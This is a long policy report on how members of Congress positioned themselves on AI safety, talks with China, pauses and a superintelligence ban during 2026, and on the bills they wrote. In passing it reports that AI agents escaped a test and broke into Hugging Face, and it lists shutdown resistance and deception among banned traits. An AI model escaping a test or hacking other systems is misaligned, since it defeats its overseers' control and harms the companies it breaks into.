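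A public panel is poor evidence that Sanders belonged to a Chinese influence campaign about American data centres, though China may well run such campaigns. He had announced his bill for a moratorium on new data centres in March, a month before the Chinese scientists spoke. The scientists' official ties are a fair reason to wonder how freely they could talk, but they also made the scientists useful, since any agreement would have to be with the Chinese state. By July the administration was planning its own AI talks with Beijing, which Bessent was due to lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

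### Where members stood in August 2026

Even members who favoured dealing with China usually wanted to discuss subjects other than AI. Four senators from both parties visited in May, shortly before Trump's summit with Xi. Their leader, Steve Daines of Montana, hoped the summit would produce deals on "Boeing, beef and beans", as Semafor's *Boeing, beef and beans* reported. That same week, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let scientists draw up red lines for dangerous AI behaviour and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. He compared the task to the arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated.

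In July, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to set up a domestic framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Meanwhile, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

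In a letter on 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, quoting their companies' promises to stop if the risks became too great. He warned that senators would act if the companies did not. He asked nothing of China in the letter, so he was seeking a pause by American companies alongside the treaty he had requested in May.

The table groups some of the most visible members by what they had asked for. A member can hold more than one position. The first two positions involve no agreement with China.

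| Position | Members | What they had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead of China | Moolenaar, Crawford, Mast, Banks, Warren, Torres | Tighter chip controls, faster development at home, or both |
| Safety rules at home | Krishnamoorthi, Warner | AI that follows human values and the law; tests before deployment |
| Dialogue | Sanders | Scientists from both countries sharing technical information |
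| Safety-standards agreement | Moulton, Sanders | Limits on extreme uses, especially in war; red lines for dangerous behaviour |
| Pause | Sanders | A voluntary stop by three American companies |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders | Progress towards a treaty |

No member of comparable prominence seems to have asked for a negotiated slowdown or an open-ended halt. When Sanders announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

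## Which legislators changed position in late 2026, and how far?

Bernie Sanders had little support in Congress when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Within three weeks, 29 House Democrats and 17 Democratic senators had signed letters urging the Trump administration to negotiate with China on AI safety. Few of them wanted a ban like Sanders's, and some demanded tighter chip controls in the same week.

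### A breach, a resignation and an essay

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anthropic reported a similar scare.

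Some senators first responded by asking for domestic rules. In a letter published on 4 August by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), Democratic senators urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework for frontier models. They cited the breach, which OpenAI had not instructed its models to carry out, as a reason for federal oversight. But they also stressed America's "competitive lead". According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, they feared that unpredictable policy would push customers towards Chinese models.

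Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, and his warning went viral. Members of Congress reacted within a day. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on guardrails and testing. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation.

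On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that he feared a swarm of agents like the one in July could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed within hours. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety.

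The three men went further than the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, who had asked only for help building the tools for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist had also written about "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", but the Center for American Progress pointed out before the September talks with China that the company had not begun a formal pause.

The companies' restraint remained modest. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors (Phillips, *Call Me A Radical*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described this as halting development, but IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* more accurately called it a delay. If frontier training compute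 keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows by about a fifth in six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the same day that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Three days after Amodei's September essay, the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Common Dreams (2026), the scheduled speakers included Sanders, Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Don Beyer and Bill Foster, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and Steve Bannon. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called in his speech for an end to the "AI arms race". President Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before.

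### What the two letters requested

On 18 September, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 other House Democrats in writing to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They wanted a sustained dialogue with China, starting at the following week's meetings. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

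- shared safety standards and red lines
- a standing crisis channel, also used to report anomalous events
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- talks between American and Chinese researchers

None of these necessarily limits how capable a model can become, though "red lines" could, depending on what the two governments forbade. A ban on AI that builds its own successors would restrict frontier research directly, while a ban on models that help people make pathogens would let developers keep building stronger models as long as they could block that use. The signatories described their purpose as "focused and practical", which suggests that most of them had the milder kind of red line in mind.

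The 17 senators, led by Van Hollen, wrote to Trump on 23 September, the day before his planned meeting with Xi Jinping. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, presented the letter as a call for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes passages about testing, oversight, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verification.

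IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as part of efforts to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. A Greek account of Politico's reporting, Enikos' *Politico* (2026), gives the idea much more prominence and describes the goal as an agreement to slow or even temporarily pause development. Cantwell's press release and Politico could leave readers with quite different ideas of what the senators wanted.

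The most cautious reading is that all 17 wanted common standards and were willing to have the president discuss a pause. A senator who asked Trump to "consider" a pause could consistently vote against it later. Even so, few members had been willing to put their names to the idea a month earlier. The signatories compared the task with nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow, and said that Congress should not wait for Beijing before strengthening safeguards at home.

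### The members who wanted more

Casar wanted the United States to stop first. At a Politico event on 16 September, he called for a pause on frontier development while the government set up an AI safety agency, and for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk. His bill with Sanders would also ban superintelligence permanently. He compared the race to driving toward a cliff, where the winner is the first to go over.

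He gave two reasons for not waiting for the treaty. American restraint would show Beijing that Washington was serious, and it would slow Chinese companies too, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones. The second reason has some merit, but having less to copy would probably not slow them for long.

Sanders made a similar request at the Pro-Human Assembly. He wanted a complete ban on superintelligence, a pause until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models, and a treaty between Trump and Xi, because "none of this can just happen in the United States alone". On 2 December he called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. In the accounts by Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, and Yeni Şafak, *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he asked Congress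 for legislation but did not mention a treaty.

The declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats will control the Senate. But many Democrats prefer narrower measures, such as safety reviews and mandatory incident reports.

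Khanna came closest to saying what a treaty should contain. He is now the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose members talked in 2025 of a new Cold War. In early December he told a shadow hearing, which Democrats held without the Republican majority, that a US–China treaty should include global pauses on self-improving AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also wanted mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing and "robust verification", according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. One of the three witnesses was Malo Bourgon, chief executive of MIRI, which wrote the strictest treaty draft.

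Khanna defined AGI as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Most people use the term for AI that matches them, so under his definition a pause on AGI is close to a ban on superintelligence and could leave weaker systems free to advance. The pause on self-improving AI might restrict developers much sooner, because AI already does a growing share of the work of building new models. Khanna did not expect a comprehensive treaty while Trump was president, and turned to narrower steps, beginning with protecting the internet from AI-driven attacks.

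James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked for much less. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, he called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China, as DiMolfetta and Robles (2026) put it in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans did. This is a good argument for a hotline but a weaker one for a halt, because a government that fears hackers might still want the most capable models to defend against them.

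The table sorts these requests by type, using the categories from the beginning of the report.

| Who and when | What they asked for | Type of request | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Hollen, 9 September | Urgent talks on guardrails and testing | Dialogue, leading to safety standards | China |
| Sanders, 15 September | A pause until a US regulator has rules; a ban on superintelligence; a treaty | Pause and superintelligence ban | China |
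| Casar, 15–16 September | The same, with the US pausing first | Pause and superintelligence ban | China |
| 29 House Democrats, 18 September | Standards, red lines, a crisis channel, limits on spread, contacts between researchers | Dialogue and safety standards | China |
| 17 senators, 23 September | A formal, verifiable agreement on standards; consideration of a mutual pause | Safety standards, with a pause as an option | China first, then many others |
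| Walkinshaw, 5 November | Permanent dialogue | Dialogue | China |
| Brian Fitzpatrick, 29 November | Guardrails that allies and China would also adopt | Safety standards, in outline | Global, including China |
| Sanders, 2 December | Legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Domestic pause and ban | None |
| Khanna, early December | Pauses on self-improving AI and AGI; kill switches, audits and verification | Pause and safety standards | China, with global pauses |

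Nobody in the table requested an open-ended halt. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in the week of Sanders's speech, an advocacy group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, but its director described the aim as a pause to give Congress time to write good laws. Very few legislators asked for a slowdown, which the company leaders had requested in September. Most wanted either less than that, in the form of standards and talks, or a full pause.

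In nearly every request, legislators treated the US and China as the only AI powers. The senators wrote that cooperation had to include many countries but "must start with" China, while the House Democrats treated other countries mainly as places where dangerous AI might spread. Apart from the global pauses Khanna proposed and Fitzpatrick's remarks, the requests contain little about what third countries would have to accept.

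### Who changed, and who spoke up for the first time

The two letters have signatures from 17 of 100 senators and 28 of 435 voting House members, plus the non-voting delegate from Washington, DC. Even these numbers overstate how many legislators changed position, because some signatories already held similar views and others had said little about the race with China.

The clearest changes are among Democrats who had treated advanced AI as an American advantage to protect. In November 2025, Wyden, Schumer and colleagues sent Trump a letter saying that strong export controls were essential to "global technological leadership". Nextgov/FCW's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) dates it to 12 November. Van Hollen, Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico signed the letter, and ten months later all three asked Trump for an agreement with China on AI.

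Van Hollen moved furthest of the three, since he led the second letter and had called for talks two weeks before it. He already supported dialogue with China, but by September he had a specific subject for it, as did Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, who also signed that month. After Trump's May summit in Beijing, the two had joined eight other Democrats in a statement that dialogue with China was "important to maintain", according to Sen. Jeff Merkley's office's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*. The same senators also faulted Trump for failing to counter China.

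Gabe Amo of Rhode Island shows a similar change in the House. An earlier letter against selling Nvidia chips to China, published by his office, gives a reason to outrun China: "the country that controls AI technology will control the future". Amo later signed the September letter, which argued that the two countries were vulnerable to the same risks. That belief is compatible with the earlier one, but it is a reason to talk to China.

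Khanna is harder to classify. In May, he and other Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wanted Trump to protect national security and put American workers first in Beijing, according to their *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026). In a December speech, he proposed a treaty with two global pauses, a large shift in seven months. But in the same speech he said that losing the AI race would be a nightmare and that Chinese cyberattacks were a strong case for staying ahead. His approach, which he called "competing with common sense", resembles Mark Beall's idea of two races, one to win and one to call off.

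Casar's public statements seem to have changed more than his beliefs. He told the Pro-Human Assembly that he had at times held back for fear of sounding alarmist. If other members had done the same, some of September's apparent converts had already been worried for a while and now felt safe saying so.

Several others had not changed much. Sanders had wanted a treaty since May. Among the signatories of the House letter, Ted Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and Dave Min had warned in April of a revolution. Cantwell had advanced a package of AI safety bills in 2024, so a letter about testing fitted her record, although its diplomatic part was new. Most of the remaining House signatories do not seem to have had a prominent position on racing China, so the letter was a first position rather than a reversal.

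Other Democrats grew more alarmed about AI without seeking an agreement with China. In November 2025, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota backed a resolution on "preserving American dominance in AI", according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). By September 2026 she was preparing a bill to make developers test models for catastrophic risks. The bill marked a real change in her priorities, but only in domestic policy.

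### Chip controls in the same week

On 23 September, the day the senators' letter went out, Warren joined Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey at a news conference on keeping advanced chips from China. Schumer accused Trump of giving Beijing what it needed "to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The previous week, IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026) reported similar demands from other lawmakers. In November, Schumer was still pressing for three chip bills, and Warren and the Republican Jim Banks jointly called for stronger controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*.

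These positions are partly compatible. Casar wanted export controls to limit the spread of dangerous systems. But the chip bills are also meant to keep China behind, and Beijing has objected that such measures would harm international trade and disrupt semiconductor supply chains. Warren wanted Congress to settle export policy by law, outside Trump's talks with China, which would protect the controls from a president she did not trust to keep them. It would also remove one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for limits on training.

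### Alarm among Republicans

Republican leaders mostly continued to describe AI as a race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into regulating AI in an emergency session. He preferred to bring in the companies' leaders to talk. Brett Guthrie, who had spoken of an AI arms race in January, said at the same Politico event as Casar that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow.

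Guthrie's objection is a serious problem for the American pause, the first part of Casar's plan. It is a weaker objection to the treaty, since an enforceable and verifiable treaty would not rely on Chinese altruism. The 17 senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, which would avoid the problem if each country could check that the other had paused. Guthrie did not say in his remark whether they could.

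Four prominent Republicans did express alarm:

- Luna wanted a special session, which put her at odds with Johnson.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri told Altman that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach.
- Blackburn was on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly.
- Ted Cruz of Texas said "This is scary stuff" on television and hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill.

None of the four seems to have backed an agreement with China. Cruz, at least, saw his fear of AI as a reason to test it at home and stay ahead. He had warned against ceding leadership in AI as early as 2016, and he said that if killer robots were inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with activist groups.

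Steve Daines of Montana welcomed Trump's September summit with Xi and the two governments' talks on AI. But he still said the United States had to keep leading in "this AI race", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. In May he had hoped for deals on Boeing, beef and beans, so AI was at least a new item on the agenda.

The exception was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, a member of the House Intelligence Committee. On 29 November he said that guardrails had to be "a global solution", because American companies would lose if they adopted them and China did not, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. He thought China should want to join. Guthrie shared the fear of restraining only American companies, but had concluded that the United States should not restrain them. Fitzpatrick had just lost his seat, so he was freer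 to disagree with his party but had only weeks left to act.

### Why September?

The breach is an obvious cause of the change, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The senators cited safety incidents in their letter, yet Warner and his colleagues already knew about the breach on 4 August, when they asked for a domestic framework to preserve the American lead and did not seek an agreement with China.

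The warnings from inside the industry fit the timing better. Van Hollen called for talks the day after Coxon resigned and three days before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted him. The House Democrats cited the previous week's warnings from people at Anthropic and OpenAI. Policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That seems doubtful after years of open letters and hearings, though politicians may find a researcher who gives up a job at a leading lab easier to believe than one who has campaigned for years.

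Trump's allies suspected that the warnings were coordinated. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism", and others pointed to ties between Anthropic staff and the nonprofits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Coordination could explain why so many warnings came at once, but members could not judge from it whether the warnings were true, and OpenAI had reported the breach itself.

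Voters gave members a reason to say something before the November elections. But the public had been uneasy about AI for at least a year, so public opinion explains why members hurried better than why they turned from racing China to seeking an agreement. The House had four legislative days left before the campaign, enough time for a member to sign a letter but almost certainly not to pass a bill. For Democrats, writing to a Republican administration also carried little political risk, and they could attack Trump both for talking too little with Xi about safety and for conceding too much to him on chips.

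The summit shaped the letters. Trump and Xi had also met in May, when Sanders asked for a treaty and attracted little support, so a meeting alone was not enough to win members over. In September, members had a new fear and a date by which to raise it. The House Democrats asked for talks to begin at the following week's meetings, and the senators wrote on the eve of the leaders' meeting. Members probably wrote so little about other countries because Xi was the leader coming to Washington.

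## What would the bills before Congress do?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written at least seven bills that would restrict AI development, let officials stop it, or push the government into talks with China about it. Only one of the seven, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would itself pause the training of frontier models. None has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

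### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it with Casar. Ro Khanna is a cosponsor, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

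The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that met either would be illegal. The sponsors narrowed the first part before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. AI already matches skilled people at a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might have outlawed models already in use. The later wording is still broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, because a system would only need to be somewhat better than people at most things.

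The second part covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Coverage depends on what a system can do, so even an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could be illegal.

The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring list more traits, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run despite attempts to shut the system down. These look more like precursors, though the firm presents them as the definition of superintelligence.

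AI models can already break into secured systems and speed up AI research, so this part of the bill, read literally, would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Casar seems to want that, since he said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons or to develop new AI in place of humans. Officials may not be able to test for such traits reliably, and a treaty would face the same problem.

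The pause depends on training compute. The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Because both kinds of operation count, developers could not avoid the limit by changing the number format they train in. OpenAI passed 10²⁵ with GPT-4 in 2023, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s could reach it in about two weeks.

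This limit is ten times as high as the one in MIRI's treaty draft, and a company could train another DeepSeek-R1 without reaching it. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the department would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capabilities steady, and after two years the limit would be close to MIRI's.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard. The ban on fine-tuning would stop companies from improving their existing models through post-training. But the sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers often remove capabilities by training a model further, so the bill would need an exception for that work.

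The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, even if no one had learned how to control superintelligence. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules, or prolong it, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving posts empty. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already had staff. A department that had to hire its AI experts would probably take longer to staff.

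After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before releasing one to the public. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Even so, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

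The international clause would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. According to the sponsors, the clause concerns the permanent ban, and the American pause would begin whether or not any other country paused too.

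Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address competition from abroad. American negotiators would have less to offer Beijing on training if American companies had already stopped, though they could still offer to ease export controls.

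### Verification without a halt

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a Californian elected as a Republican, announced a very different proposal the same week. They want binding, verifiable safeguards with China but would not limit what American companies may build. According to IANS, their bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate rules on model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance. The talks would focus on loss of control, AI systems that fail to pursue their intended purposes, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The two governments would also set up a hotline for urgent warnings.

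Much of the bill concerns experts, who would start work before the diplomats. It would remove legal barriers that prevent American AI safety specialists from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese ones. These barriers probably include export rules, which can treat sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner as an export. The bill would also give $100 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification with industry, universities and civil society. The State and Commerce departments would update Congress on the negotiations every month.

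Liccardo argues that political leaders cannot negotiate fruitfully until specialists have agreed on how to measure safety and check compliance. That work would be useful whatever the two governments later decided to limit. A member of Congress who wants the United States to stay ahead would also give up little by supporting it, because American companies could go on training stronger models during the talks and perhaps after an agreement. Verification makes such a deal acceptable to people who distrust Beijing. Liccardo says he distrusts it too, and compares the talks with those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The bill would have lost much of this appeal if it had called for a halt.

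American participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, sensitive information about cybersecurity or national security, or anything that could support distillation. The Commerce Department would also have to seek protection against distillation.

These limits could make the safeguards hard to verify. A foreign inspector might want to question a model directly to check whether the company has tested it honestly, but a rival could use even a modest number of the answers for distillation. The bill would require less of companies than a halt would, but a halt would in some respects be easier to verify, because inspectors could count chips and check how companies were using them without studying a model's answers.

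### The data centre moratorium

Sanders had already tried to restrain AI by limiting data centres. On 25 March he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the legislation with him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 55 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

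Existing data centres could keep running, so companies could still train larger models by extending training runs or using chips that now serve customers. The bill would slow frontier AI by limiting the growth of American computing power, but nobody could say in advance by how much.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and protect electricity customers, the environment and communities near data centres. Most of these conditions have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI, so Congress could agree on safety rules and still leave the moratorium in place because of a dispute over subsidies or union jobs.

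From the day it took effect, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. The United States does not have such laws itself, and probably no other country has the full set, so the ban would at first apply to Britain and Japan as well as China.

MIRI also wants to deny chips to countries that refuse to join a halt, but it wants a coalition to agree on the rules first. Under S. 4214, other governments would have to adopt rules like those Congress had chosen. The bill does not instruct the US government to negotiate with them, although its findings say that Demis Hassabis would be willing to support a pause, and Dario Amodei would be willing to support a slowdown, if other countries did the same.

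Treaty inspectors might find the bill's reporting rules useful. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Outsiders could use the energy figures to estimate how many chips each site was running.

### Could the government order a stop?

Four other bills would give officials new powers over AI companies without imposing an immediate halt. If the US promised Beijing in a treaty that it would restrain American companies, it would need the legal power to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares three of the bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

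- **The SAFE AI Act** comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same short name.) Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".
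- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a licence before a company released an advanced model. Officials could stop a release by refusing approval, without having to show that there was an emergency.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring describe this power in the original bill, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.
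- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power extends to training, but to use it officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult while tests of AI models are so immature. Schiff's licensing rule would avoid that problem. But as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the rule applies to releases, so a company might still train a model and use it privately to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would deal with that risk more directly because its tests cover internal use. The Kill Switch Act could limit the damage from an accident but would usually apply only after one had begun.

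The Trump administration's position on licensing is unclear. The Standard reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licences before release, but Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both could be right if companies now wait for government approval without being legally required to.

### Could it limit the pace?

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four bills that would create a direct power to slow AI development. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

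Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that training compute could at most double each year. If computing power counts as an input, CAISI could apply that limit to American companies without another law. But the wording suggests that companies might propose their own bounds, so much would depend on which bounds CAISI accepted.

Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about elevenfold in that time. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, so until then the government could stop a dangerous model but could not limit the overall pace of frontier AI development.

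The other three bills could affect the pace only indirectly. Slow licensing under the MONITOR Act would delay releases, but not necessarily training. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors largely unaided. It would also treat such work as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the emergency power survives the revision, the Commerce Secretary might be able to stop a company's automated research, but only in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act does not appear to limit the pace.

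Khanna plans a stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.

The table shows where the seven bills stood on 5 December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Domestic limit | International clause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders; Casar, with Ansari and Khanna among the supporters in the House | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause above 10²⁵ operations until a new department has staff and rules | Pursue agreements, allied coordination and export controls to prevent superintelligence worldwide | In the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee |
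| Liccardo–Kiley proposal | Liccardo, Kiley | None | Negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards and a hotline with China | Sponsors announced it in September |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Sanders; Ocasio-Cortez in the House | No building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes specified laws | No exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | In the Senate Commerce Committee since March |
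| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Emergency stops; power to block releases; bounds on the growth of capabilities or inputs | None apparent | Sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Licence before release | None apparent | Schiff introduced it in the week of 30 November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan; Obernolte on the original only | Power to block dangerous models; audits of self-improvement | None apparent | In the House since July; Trahan outlined the revision on 19 November |
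| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents | None apparent | Introduced on 23 July |

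## When is it rational to race, and when to stop together?

Sanders and Casar would stop American companies before China agreed to anything, while Liccardo and Kiley would negotiate without stopping anyone. Which plan is wiser depends largely on what each government would do if it expected the other to stop, and if it expected the other to carry on.

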